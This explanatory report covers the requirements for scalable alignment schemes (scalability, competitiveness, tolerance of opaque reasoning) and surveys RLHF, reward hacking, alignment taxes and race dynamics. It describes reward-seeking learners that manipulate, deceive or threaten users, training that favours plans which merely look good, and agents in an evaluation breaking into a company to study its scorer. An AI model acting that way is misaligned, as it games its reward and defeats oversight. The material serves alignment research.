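# Requirements for a scalable alignment scheme: lasting as capability grows, costing little, and not needing humans to understand the model

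## Preference training and the origin of the three requirements

An alignment scheme is a procedure for training and overseeing an AI model so that it tries to do what its overseers intend. The overseer is the person, AI system, or combination of the two that judges the model's behaviour and supplies the training signal. Researchers have proposed many such schemes, and since 2017 some have also written down what a scheme would have to achieve before anyone could rely on it for very capable systems. This report examines three requirements: a scheme should keep working as models grow more capable, cost little compared with building a model without any alignment effort, and not need people to understand how the model reasons. Researchers stated the first two outright in 2017 and 2018. The third follows from them, given one further assumption about how capable models will reason.

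### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining. Developers feed text to a neural network, a program of many connected units, and have it predict what comes next. When the prediction is wrong, a procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts the strength of each connection to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, reports that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

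The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information but only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, receives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

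Those later stages are called post-training. Developers usually begin by having the model imitate example answers, which teaches it to reply to a question instead of extending it. They then use preference training, which turns judgements about which of two replies is better into a training signal. This is useful because nobody can write a formula for a considerate reply, but most people can tell which of two replies is more considerate. A comparison applies to the whole answer, whereas imitation pushes the model word by word towards one particular answer. Comparisons also show the model what to avoid.

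The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices by giving each answer a single score. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. According to Lambert, OpenAI used about 10,000 example answers, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, then 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. The reward model matters because it can score far more answers than people could read.

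Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of the answer people chose relative to the one they rejected. Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and reported that it did as well as existing RLHF algorithms or better, with almost no tuning.

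Developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this method as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based checker. The checker tests, for example, whether a sum is right or a program runs correctly. This stage was small at first but has grown quickly. For DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous in early 2025, Lambert gives a figure of 147,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. By 2026, a single experiment on how to scale up such training could take 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours.

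*Olmo 3* (2025) documents the whole process of making the Olmo 3 family of models, and shows how the stages fit together. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measures the energy used to develop the family, the version for ordinary instructions is trained first by imitation, then with DPO, then on checkable tasks. The reasoning version goes through the same stages with worked reasoning in its training data. Other developers use different methods, and some now train around ten specialist models and merge their skills into one. Preference training is now one stage among many, but it still deals with everything a checker cannot check, such as whether advice was honest or whether a plan had side effects that its user would have minded.

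Training on checkable tasks also changed what a model writes. A reasoning model produces a chain of thought, which is text in which it works on the problem before answering. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until someone grinds it. A model without a chain of thought immediately answers "sugar cube" and then explains away the fact that sugar is white. A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settles on the coffee bean. Anyone who reads its chain of thought can see which answers it considered and why it rejected the others.

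That is attractive to an overseer. But the chain of thought is text that the model outputs, and it may not match the computation that produced it. Interpretability is the study and use of that internal computation, which, according to the report, remains poorly understood.

### The lists of 2017 and 2018

The requirements are older than almost all of these methods. In February 2017 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a list of three properties that he thought should guide the field: a scheme should be secure, competitive and scalable. That same year, he and several colleagues used the method that would become RLHF to show that an agent could learn Atari games from people's comparisons of short stretches of play. In Lambert's history, the first work applying the method to language models followed in 2019.

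By "secure" Christiano meant that a scheme should hold up in the least convenient case, as if nature were an adversary looking for its weak points, and that its designers should be able to argue in advance that it will, instead of trying it and seeing what happens. He asked that an AI system never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, not that it perform well on every input, which no system can do. A competitive scheme produces systems as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build by any means. A scalable scheme keeps working just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful.

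The following year, a group mostly at DeepMind drew up its own list of requirements. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent on it. They wanted the scheme to be scalable, economical and pragmatic. A pragmatic scheme need only be a minimal working product, good enough for its makers to be confident that new systems are more aligned than current ones. They point out that people have flown to the moon even though physicists have not unified gravity with the other forces.

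| What the scheme should do | Christiano, 2017 | Leike and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working as capability grows | Scalable: works as well when learning becomes much more powerful | Scalable: extends to agents with superhuman performance in many domains |
| Cost little | Competitive: alignment takes a shrinking fraction of the resources | Economical: no drawback in cost or performance |
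| Give enough assurance | Secure: holds in the worst case | Pragmatic: more aligned than current systems |
| Work without human understanding | Not on the list | Not on the list |

The lists agree on two properties, and both want a low cost for the same reason. If aligned systems are slower or weaker, somebody will have a reason to build unaligned ones. Christiano thought that the most efficient systems would then come from whoever accepted the largest risk, and Leike and colleagues want to remove the incentive. Their wording differs slightly, since Leike and colleagues want no drawback at all, whereas Christiano accepts a cost that shrinks as a fraction of the total.

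The two lists conflict on how much assurance to require, partly because they were written for different purposes. Christiano wanted a standard for research ideas that was too strict to meet with a hopeful guess about the future. The DeepMind group was proposing something to build, and a builder who waits for worst-case guarantees may never build anything. One can leave this disagreement open and still hold a scheme to the two properties common to both lists. Scalability also covers some of what "secure" requires. A powerful learner rewarded for a high score will find whatever scores highly, including flaws in the scoring, so a scheme that survives such a learner has withstood something close to Christiano's adversary.

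### Where the third requirement comes from

Neither list includes the requirement that a scheme work without humans understanding the model. Leike and colleagues treat interpretability as helpful but not required. They discuss it as one of five ways to build trust in an agent after training, along with design choices, testing, formal verification and theoretical guarantees.

Their proposal instead assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. If so, an overseer can train an agent to do things the overseer could not do, without needing to understand how the agent did them. They concede exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as finding the answer. Their remedy is to ask for an explanation as well, because an explanation is usually easier to evaluate than to write. That is probably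 right for most questions people ask today, but it makes the scheme depend on human understanding again, since somebody has to follow the explanation.

One reason to want a scheme that doesn't need humans to understand the model is that requiring such understanding can make the model perform worse. Suppose a developer tries to be safe by allowing only plans that people can follow. Leike and colleagues mention the 37th move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in a famous game, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. An overseer who vetoed every move that looked wrong to a person would have vetoed that one and given up the advantage. Christiano's account of competitiveness already covers this case, because he asks that alignment techniques not restrict developers' choices, and a ban on plans that people cannot follow restricts them severely.

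Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make this argument explicitly in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery, and picks the sequence of actions it predicts will turn out best. Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Developers could refuse to build systems that choose such "incomprehensible plans", but they argue that if choosing them turns out to be very effective, there may be strong incentives to build such systems, and someone may deploy them despite the risk.

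The same report argues that keeping the powerful system and teaching people what it has learned may also take a lot of computation. Gradient descent finds whatever predicts the data well, while people learn by experiment and argument, and nothing guarantees that the two processes reach a given piece of knowledge with the same effort. The report compares a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The explaining model might well take much more computation to train. The authors want a scheme that needs only slightly more computation than the unaligned benchmark, which is the system a developer would get from the same ingredients with no effort at alignment. Fully educating the human overseers may not fit within that limit.

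Both halves of the argument for the low-cost requirement depend on claims that Christiano and colleagues did not measure. They worry about a world in which incomprehensible plans work very well, and they call it plausible that explanation takes more resources than prediction. If plans that people can follow turn out to work nearly as well as those they can't, banning the latter would sacrifice little performance, and this argument for the requirement would fail.

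The other argument is based on scalability and does not depend on any claim about prices. A scheme in which people must follow every step works only until they no longer can. It may work very well before then, which makes it tempting. Christiano gave the example of city planning in 2017. Developers could train a system to make human-level judgements about city layouts by rewarding plans that sound good to people. To get superhuman judgements they would need some other signal, and he could not see where it would come from short of spending billions of dollars trying out the system's ideas. A developer who reaches this limit can stop there and accept a weaker system, which again conflicts with the requirement that the scheme cost little. Or the overseers can keep approving steps they do not follow, and training then rewards whatever looks right to them.

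This derivation assumes, without showing, that the most capable models will reason in ways that people cannot follow. If they do, a scalable and competitive scheme must tolerate such reasoning. But someone can want both properties and still expect models to keep doing their serious thinking in readable text. If that expectation is right, the third requirement guards against something that does not happen. Much current safety practice relies on this expectation, which is easy to miss when the third requirement is left inside the other two. That is the best reason to state the requirement separately, even though doing so adds nothing for someone who already expects opaque reasoning. The requirement is called opacity tolerance for short. People may still read a chain of thought or look inside a model, as long as the scheme also works when neither helps.

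Each requirement is a question one can ask about any scheme. "Optimizer" in the first question means the training process and the model it produces, which together search for behaviour that scores well.

- **Scalability:** does the scheme survive a far better optimizer?
- **Competitiveness:** does its share of total cost shrink?
- **Opacity tolerance:** does its signal stay correct when no human can follow the reasoning?

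## Scalability

A scalable alignment scheme keeps working as models grow stronger, without needing large new inventions. A scheme that works on every model today may not be scalable, because it may depend on those models being weak. The fullest account of the idea is *Scalable AI control*, an essay that Christiano wrote for his blog and that also appeared on the reference site Arbital. By "AI control" he meant getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities.

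Christiano measures success by the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can serve other values. A gap could open if developers become very good at building systems that pursue a reward signal or a simple explicit goal, but human values fit neither. The most capable systems would then pursue stand-ins for what people want. Because some values are inherently harder to realise than others, he compares performance on subgoals that help with almost any values, such as staying secure. There is a gap if a system can protect itself much better than it can protect its user.

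When Christiano wrote the essay, he saw no such gap in existing systems, so researchers had little to experiment on. They could instead study scalability by asking which techniques of the time would keep working, or preferably work better, as systems improved, and which would break down or need a steady supply of new ideas.

### Which progress, and how much extra work

Calling an alignment scheme scalable means little without specifying the kind of progress it should withstand. AI can advance in several ways, and a scheme might cope with faster computers but fail on a new kind of model. Christiano starts with simple, foreseeable progress, such as faster computers, better optimization methods and richer types of model that are easier to optimize. A scheme that can handle these can then be tested on harder cases, including techniques that are impractical today and specific capabilities that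 future systems might have. Ideally it would also keep working after developments that nobody has anticipated, but he thought the foreseeable ones were hard enough for now.

He was an optimist, so he also had to say which future he was preparing for. He guessed that doing nothing about alignment would scale perfectly well to the progress that actually happens, because he expected that by the time developers are good at building systems that do anything, they will be good at building systems that do what people want. He still proposed a research programme, and he explained why by comparing it to safety work at a car company. An engineer working on safety features for the 2018 model would not stop because the model will obviously include all reasonable precautions, since the engineer's job is to think of those precautions. Similarly, a researcher imagines an unfavourable path of progress and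 looks for work that would make it harmless. A scheme that fails on such a path has a real flaw, even if the path is unlikely.

The last qualification is that a scalable technique may need some extra work, since hardly any algorithm carries over to a very different setting without changes. Christiano would be happy with a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or one that took a constant amount of work to apply to each new problem. He objects to a technique that will keep working only with insights nobody has yet, an unknown and possibly large amount of further work, or work that is large relative to all AI research. He doesn't say how much work between these extremes would be too much. But relying on missing insights is a different problem from needing a lot of work, because developers can't plan for a discovery the way they can for known work.

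### The limit test

Christiano gives a more precise test of scalability for systems that learn from feedback. Reinforcement learning and supervised learning, which trains a system on correct answers, both produce systems that optimize an objective defined by a training signal, and it is easy to imagine a system that optimizes the same signal better. The test is whether anyone would want the scheme's output if the training signal stayed the same but the learner always chose the output with the highest possible signal.

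Let *r*(*x*) be the signal that an output *x* receives, and *v*(*x*) its real value to the overseer. A weak learner chooses from a small range of outputs, over which *r* and *v* may agree closely. The perfect learner chooses the *x* with the highest *r* among all possible outputs. The scheme fails if that *x* has a low *v*, however well *r* and *v* agree everywhere else. For example, a person who reads ten ordinary party plans will probably rank them about right. But among ten million plans, there may well be one that reads better than all the others and would make a bad party, and the perfect learner would choose that plan.

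The test exposes schemes that work only because the learner is limited in some unstated way. Christiano credits the general approach to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research nonprofit. MIRI applies it to any precisely defined objective, not just feedback. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, calls his own version the omnipotence test.

Christiano's version assumes that reinforcement learning, broadly understood, will remain a dominant method in AI, and that nobody will get better at designing rewards. Although he considered the first assumption plausible but unlikely, it has held up well, since developers now use so much reinforcement learning after pretraining. He considered the second implausible, but made it anyway because keeping the reward signal fixed exposes its flaws. If the reward improves along with the learner, a scheme may work well, but only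 as long as someone keeps improving the reward.

Failing the test does not show when a scheme will fail. No real learner searches every possible output, and a flaw that only a perfect learner could find may never matter. Researchers also cannot run the test as an experiment, so Christiano considered some substitutes, such as studying tasks where AI systems already outperform people and people cannot easily judge the results. He also described a game in which a weak AI system has a goal it has trouble communicating, and a much stronger one has to help. Researchers could then observe a very unequal partnership before people are in one themselves. But he saw a good chance that the game would mislead them. For example, the weak system could pass its reward signal to the strong one, whereas a human user has no such signal to pass on.

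### The party planner and the human driver

Christiano gives two examples of schemes that do not scale. In the first, a user controls a reinforcement learner's reward with a button. The user asks for something, the learner tries to do it, and the user presses the button if it succeeds. With luck, the learner comes to understand requests and carry them out. Christiano thought this approach was fine for the systems of the time, except that nobody could build one capable enough to make it worthwhile.

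Suppose the learner becomes a world-class party planner, and the user, a worse planner, cannot reliably tell a great plan from one that merely reads well. The reward depends on the user's judgement, so training favours plans that look good to the user over plans that would make a good party, even if nobody intends any deception.

A still more capable learner that pursues reward can do just as well by manipulating, deceiving or threatening the user into pressing the button, because the press produces the reward whether or not the user is happy. Christiano contrasts this with what the same learner could do for itself. If its income depended on throwing parties, it would apply all its skill to arranging the most profitable party it could. It would be fully competent on its own behalf but only partly so on the user's, and Christiano wants to close that gap.

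In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. This fits the prediction that capable learners will turn their attention from the task to whatever scores it, but it is only one case, and studying a scorer falls short of seizing control of it.

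The other example is a self-driving car that copies people. Developers record an expert's driving along with the car's sensor readings, train a model to predict what the expert would do, and have the car do that. Christiano supposes for the sake of argument that the car drives acceptably, although he notes that the method has serious problems in practice. Under the limit test, the learner predicts perfectly, so the car drives exactly as the expert would. When the car in front brakes, a person takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond, even if they were expecting it. The model reproduces this delay, although the car's computer could have reacted much sooner.

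This car never turns against its passengers, but it stops improving once it drives as well as the person it copies, while other cars keep getting better. A developer could get better driving by specifying the goal (avoid crashes, ride smoothly, arrive quickly) and letting the system work out how to achieve it. But then somebody has to write down the goal or reward the car for reaching it, which brings back the problems with the button. A developer who gives up imitation because it is too weak may therefore end up with a less safe scheme.

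Neither scheme is scalable, but they fail in different ways. As the learner improves, the button scheme stops being aligned because the learner gets better at something other than what the user wants, whereas the imitation scheme stops being useful because further improvement adds nothing once the learner has matched the human. The imitation stage of post-training is similar to the imitation scheme, and RLHF is similar to the button scheme. Researchers have measured the button scheme's kind of failure in language models, where it is called overoptimization.

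Engineers often call a system scalable if it can run on more computers. Both schemes easily meet that standard, even though they fail Christiano's. A developer can give the party planner a thousand times more computation, and training will run without errors while the plans get steadily more persuasive. Rising scores are not evidence of scalability in Christiano's sense, because they come from the same signal whose reliability is in doubt.

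### Why ask for so much

*Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017), the post in which Christiano listed his requirements, describes scalability as extremely demanding. The requirement probably excludes any scheme with a hand-written reward function, and Christiano expected it also to exclude any scheme that needs people to hand-craft detailed starting assumptions about human values. He still wanted readers to argue with the strong form of the requirement rather than quietly settle for a milder one, and he gave three reasons for this.

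His main reason is that this requirement keeps researchers honest. People are easily too optimistic about how long an unscalable scheme will work. Anyone can say that a method will probably last long enough, and it is hard to prove them wrong until the method fails. Researchers who have to explain why a scheme would survive a much more powerful learner must produce an argument that other people can check.

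Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, objected to this in a comment when the Alignment Forum republished the post in January 2019. He thought the requirements were very hard to satisfy and not strictly necessary for a good outcome. Christiano's strategy is to aim for something known to be sufficient and weaken it only if he finds a fundamental obstacle. Shah worried that the requirements might be impossible to meet without anyone being able to show that they are. Researchers could then spend years on guaranteed robustness without achieving it or learning why, while every system they trained was robust enough to avoid catastrophe. His example is about security, but it applies equally to scalability, since a scheme that nobody can defend against a perfect optimizer might still survive every optimizer that people build.

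Christiano had partly anticipated this in his post. He had not yet seen a fundamental obstruction, and until he did, he thought there was a significant chance that the goals were achievable, or nearly so. He thought that if there is an obstruction, understanding it would improve later research and give society time to build institutions that can cope with imperfect alignment. Shah doubted that anyone would find one, because the search depends mainly on conceptual thinking, and he was pessimistic that this often produces such definite knowledge. He held this last view less firmly than the rest, since he could name a few cases where conceptual thinking had been very important.

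Shah is right that the strong form is not necessary. Christiano's argument about honesty shows that people are bad at predicting when a scheme will fail, but this doesn't mean that a scheme which fails in the limit will fail in practice. The argument is much better as advice on how to examine a proposal. Anyone can find the flaw in the reward button in a few minutes, without an experiment. But a developer who relies on the button needs to know how capable a party planner must be before its users start approving bad parties, and that is much harder to work out.

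The next reason is that if AI systems take over much of AI research, capabilities may change so quickly that a scheme needing regular repair fails between repairs. Shah is less worried about this as well. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he was more confident than MIRI that researchers would fix problems as they came up. In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host summarised his view as being that ordinary techniques, of the kind AI companies already use, will probably prevent catastrophic misalignment. Shah replied that he had several separate reasons for thinking so.

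Developers can reasonably expect to repair failures that people notice in time. If a model insults its users or deletes their files, its developers have every reason to fix it and usually get the chance. The party planner's first failure is different because the user approves the plan and presses the button, so it looks like success to the developer. Slow progress would help only if someone eventually compared the plans with the parties. For many tasks, such as advice on a thirty-year policy, the results can be compared with the advice only when it is too late to help much.

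Christiano's remaining reason is that a scheme that does not scale needs continuing research just to keep up, and if that research becomes expensive, developers have to choose between alignment and capability. This is the weakest of his reasons, because he concedes that modest upkeep would be acceptable and nobody knows how much will be needed. He has a good reply to people who expect more computing power to make the problem easier. They should be able to explain how it would help, and a precise enough explanation would itself be a scalable proposal, though perhaps one that involves continuing human effort.

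### How long a scheme has to last

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects the strong form for a different reason. He defines solving the alignment problem as building superintelligent AI agents without losing control to them, and becoming able to get their main benefits safely. By "superintelligent" he means vastly better than human experts at practically every cognitive task, and the least capable system that meets this description is enough. He contrasts this with "safety at all scales", which would require people to be in a position to continue safely up to the most powerful agents any technology could produce. He thinks people who talk about scalable solutions sometimes mean this, or the stricter requirement that the same techniques work all the way up.

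Carlsmith sees no need for people to work out now how to keep AI safe at every future level of capability. Once they have safe superintelligent help, they can use it to plan the next increase in capability. These systems might not find a safe way to go further, and people would then have to deal with that. But he argues that if the systems fail while trying their hardest, humans planning in advance would have failed too.

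The same reasoning applies to a lower target. Carlsmith sees a case for focusing on an earlier milestone: safe access to AI systems that are less than superintelligent but can still greatly improve the safety of what comes next. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* similarly treats systems of intermediate capability as the most direct responsibility of human alignment researchers. On this proposal, a scheme needs to last only until AI systems can do alignment research well. Those systems would then look for a scheme for more capable models, with people checking as much as they can.

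This substantially reduces what people have to achieve. It also weakens the argument from speed, because the systems that accelerate AI research could also accelerate the repairs. It even fits Christiano's own terms fairly well. If someone could say precisely how each generation of models will align the next, and why the extra effort stays small, the whole sequence would be a scalable scheme, even though each technique in it works for only one generation.

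The difficulty lies in handing alignment research over to AI helpers. Carlsmith accepts that the helpers must be motivated to keep their successors safe and open to correction, so whatever scheme produced the helpers must already have worked on them. It must also have worked for alignment research in particular, which is hard to oversee because much of it has no checkable answer and a mistake may show up only in a later, more powerful model. Shah, in *rohinmshah's Shortform*, compares using AI systems for this research to hiring people, including people more competent than himself. One risk he mentions is an employee whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it. He considers the risks more severe with AI but manageable in the same general way.

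An employer who is bad at evaluating research is like the user with the button, but judges research papers instead of party plans. Hiring still works, partly because employers can check references, ask other experts and wait to see how the work turns out. Some of those checks carry over to AI systems, and researchers have begun to test how well automated alignment research goes. But checking one copy of a model with another is unreliable, because the copies are likely to share the same faults, and waiting is harder to justify when capabilities are advancing fast. So a temporary scheme has to keep working at least until its overseers can tell good alignment research from research that only looks good. If it fails earlier, they may use the bad research to train the next model, which will be harder to check than the model that produced the research.

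## Competitiveness

A scheme can keep working at every level of capability and still do no good, because developers may be unwilling to use it. Christiano remarked in 2017 that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead, so a scheme should be judged by how much a developer has to give up to use it.

A competitive scheme produces aligned models that are nearly as capable as the unaligned benchmark and nearly as cheap and quick to build. Christiano adds in his January 2017 slides that this has to remain true as the ingredients of both systems improve. Each kind of AI has its own benchmark, so a scheme that is competitive for one kind may not be for another.

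Christiano likes to have a particular algorithm in mind as a benchmark. One that he described in 2018 searches over long sequences of actions, much as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero searches over moves. It predicts what people would observe after each sequence and picks the one with the highest predicted human rating. He thought that a very powerful version could plausibly outcompete people, although it would favour plans that merely look good, as the party planner does. To be competitive, an aligned system has to perform nearly as well as this search.

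Ideally, Christiano wants a scheme that needs no extra engineering for each new domain and little extra data or computation. His precise criterion is more lenient, and he would call a scheme a success if the extra resources it needs are sublinear, meaning that they grow more slowly than the total. The fraction of resources that developers devote to alignment research and to extra computation at run time should fall toward zero as systems become more powerful.

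He set the standard this high because people can easily tell whether a scheme is plausibly competitive, but not how far an uncompetitive scheme falls short. If a scheme forbids a technique, its developers will be at a disadvantage wherever that technique matters, and nobody knows in advance how much it will matter.

### Three ways of dividing the cost

*Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, defines an alignment tax as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned alternative. This includes developers' time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the highest possible tax, aligning the system makes it useless, so people must choose between an unaligned system and none.

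In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, first author on the DeepMind list and by then at OpenAI, splits the alignment tax into three kinds according to what the developer loses. A performance tax is a drop in some capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computation and pay for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

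Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of this expense did not depend on the model's size. The whole process took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in about three because it could reuse much of the data and code.

Daniel Kokotajlo starts from what it takes to win a competition. As Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, defines the terms, a system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or operate, and date-competitive if developers can create it sooner or not much later. He then imagines futures in which different qualities decide the outcome:

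- In a runaway takeoff, one system improves itself so fast that whoever builds it first gains control. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses.
- In a gradual takeover of the economy by billions of AI agents, a delay hardly matters. The most popular designs win, and they are the ones with the best combination of price and performance.
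- In a long political struggle between powerful factions, the side with the most capable AI advisers wins, and the price of the advisers matters much less.

An alignment scheme could therefore be competitive in one future and uncompetitive in another. Kokotajlo's example is impact regularization, which modifies an AI system to avoid large effects on the world. He suspects such systems would do well enough in an ordinary economy, but an AI adviser to a world leader would be useless if it avoided large effects.

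Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, divided competitiveness into two parts to compare complete proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing its entire lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

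One proposal he examines trains a model repeatedly to imitate a person who can consult the model. He expects the training to be competitive for general decision-making but not for fine motor control. The training could also fail if the accompanying safety checks rarely pass. The finished system would perform worse than hoped if the hardest problems need insights that people cannot break down into smaller questions.

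| What alignment may cost | Leike | Kokotajlo | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished system | Performance tax | Performance | Performance |
| Expense of building it | Development tax | Cost | Training |
| Expense of running it | Performance tax, converted into computation | Cost | Performance, by implication |
| Delay | Time-to-deployment tax | Date | Training, as a lost lead |

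The divisions overlap so much that it rarely matters which one a researcher uses. Delay is the item most worth listing separately, because a developer with plenty of money may still be unable to avoid it, and Christiano's criterion, which counts resources, can leave it out.

### Converting lost performance into computation

A lower test score is hard to compare with a monetary cost. Leike suggests measuring the tax by how much extra inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers, the aligned model needs to match the unaligned model's performance. If it needs *T*% more, the tax is *T*%. One way to use the extra computation is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the developer's system keeps the best. If the aligned model always needs two answers to match one from the unaligned model, its computation doubles and the tax is 100%.

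Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10% and gets a tax of 40%, but this doesn't fit his first example. Suppose there are 100 tasks and each answer takes one unit of compute. The unaligned model uses 100 units. The aligned model uses 90 units on the easy tasks and 40 on the ten hard ones, which makes 130, so the tax is 30%. In general, a model that needs *n* answers on a fraction *f* of its tasks has a tax of *f*(*n* − 1), which also gives 100% when the model always needs two.

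The 40% figure is right only if the four answers are in addition to a first attempt. The ten hard tasks then use five units each, which raises the total from 100 units to 140. A developer might do this after seeing that the first answer was bad, but could also keep that answer as one of the four, in which case the increase would be 30%.

The conversion leaves out the computation needed to choose the best answer, whether a reward model or a checker does it. If the model has lost an ability altogether, or always refuses to use it, no number of samples will bring it back, so the tax on that ability is infinite. Where the conversion works, it gives a figure that a business can use. Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company that sells access to language models, since its customers can easily switch to a competitor.

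### Working the falling share

Christiano's criterion concerns how the tax changes over time, which can matter a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of training a leading model grows fivefold each year and that oversight starts at 5% of it. If the cost of oversight grows by a factor *g* each year, its share of the training cost after *t* years is 5% × (*g*/5)^*t*.

| How the cost of oversight behaves | Growth per year | Oversight cost after three years | Training cost after three years | Oversight as a share of training |
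|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1x | 1x | 125x | 0.04% |
| Proportional to training cost | 5x | 125x | 125x | 5% |
| Grows with task length | 8x | 512x | 125x | about 20% |

A fixed cost might be writing a set of guidelines, or building a codebase that works for models of any size. A proportional cost might be running a second model that checks the first and always uses the same share of the computation. The last row represents people who review everything an AI agent does. If the agent's tasks take twice as long, there is twice as much to review. The calculation assumes that reviewers check the same number of tasks each year, at the same speed and for the same pay.

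The eightfold growth assumes that task length doubles every four months. Anthropic reported roughly that rate in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), measuring a task by how long it would take a skilled person. In May, the UK AI Security Institute had estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The fivefold growth in training cost is only an assumption. If training costs tripled each year instead, the fixed cost would still shrink to about 0.2% of the training cost, but reviewing the longer tasks would cost 95% as much as training.

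Only the fixed cost meets Christiano's criterion. The criterion seems too strict on the proportional cost, since a developer who can afford 5% today could probably afford it indefinitely. It can also be too lenient, because it ignores the size of the tax. A tax that falls from 90% to 45% and then to 22% is heading towards zero, but developers may refuse to pay it in the years when it matters.

The most worrying requirement is human labour that grows with task length, because people are slow and companies can't train more of them on demand. *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes the danger as a feedback loop in which large amounts of fast AI labour accelerate capabilities, while safety work still has to wait for scarce humans.

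### The cost in time

The best-known estimate of the delay is in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017). Yudkowsky compares two projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with broad abilities like a person's. Both have the same ideas and similar computers. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but is careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success. He claims that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. For example, the careful project would normally take at least three years if the careless one takes two, and at least two years longer if the careless one takes four years or more.

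Yudkowsky draws his evidence from other kinds of engineering. Rockets would be far cheaper if explosions were acceptable, and NASA has produced nearly bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line. A careful AI project would similarly have to build monitoring tools and test for longer. If people had to approve the system's major actions, it could go no faster than they did. Yudkowsky adds that software projects usually run into unforeseen trouble, so a planner should expect delays even if they can't name the causes.

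This is a good reason to expect some delay but a weak basis for a particular number, because the analogies come from fields where engineers design each part, whereas AI developers now train one large network and adjust it afterwards. InstructGPT's nine months, later reduced to three, suggest a much smaller delay. But those were chat models, whose failures people could survive and correct, and Leike warns that faster pipelines won't necessarily help with future systems, because more capable models will at some point need different techniques. Even if Yudkowsky's estimate is several times too high, the delay could still matter, since 100 days would be enough to lose in Kokotajlo's runaway scenario.

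### The race argument

The argument for requiring competitiveness is that developers are racing one another. If a scheme puts developers who use it at a disadvantage, some will skip it, and they will build the strongest systems. It is hard to get every developer to agree to use such a scheme, or to force them to. So unless the disadvantage is small, the strongest systems will probably be unaligned.

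Market evidence partly supports the claim that developers will skip costly alignment schemes. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and became more widely used, although Leike points out that the products also differed in other ways. He argues that even a company without competitors would be tempted to skip alignment, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and each day of delay loses sales.

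The claim that the least careful developer will build the strongest system holds only when other things are equal. A company with ten times its rival's computing power can use twice as much as an unaligned system would need (a 100% alignment tax) and still offer the stronger system. Hubinger allows for this by asking only that a leading team not lose its whole lead. Kokotajlo discusses a similar worry, that some unaligned systems will always gain an advantage by cutting ethical corners. He thinks it plausible that this advantage is small, in which case it would decide the outcome only if competition over cost and performance were extremely intense. But given enough time, many designs will compete and even small differences can add up.

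Christiano thought that enforcing rules on AI within one country was already very difficult, and that doing so internationally would be harder because a country that held back its own industry would risk falling behind a less prudent one. He expected society to accept some loss of efficiency in return for reliable alignment. In his slides, he wrote that if researchers failed to match the benchmark, a legal and political problem would remain, and its difficulty would depend on how close they got.

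### What developers did in 2026

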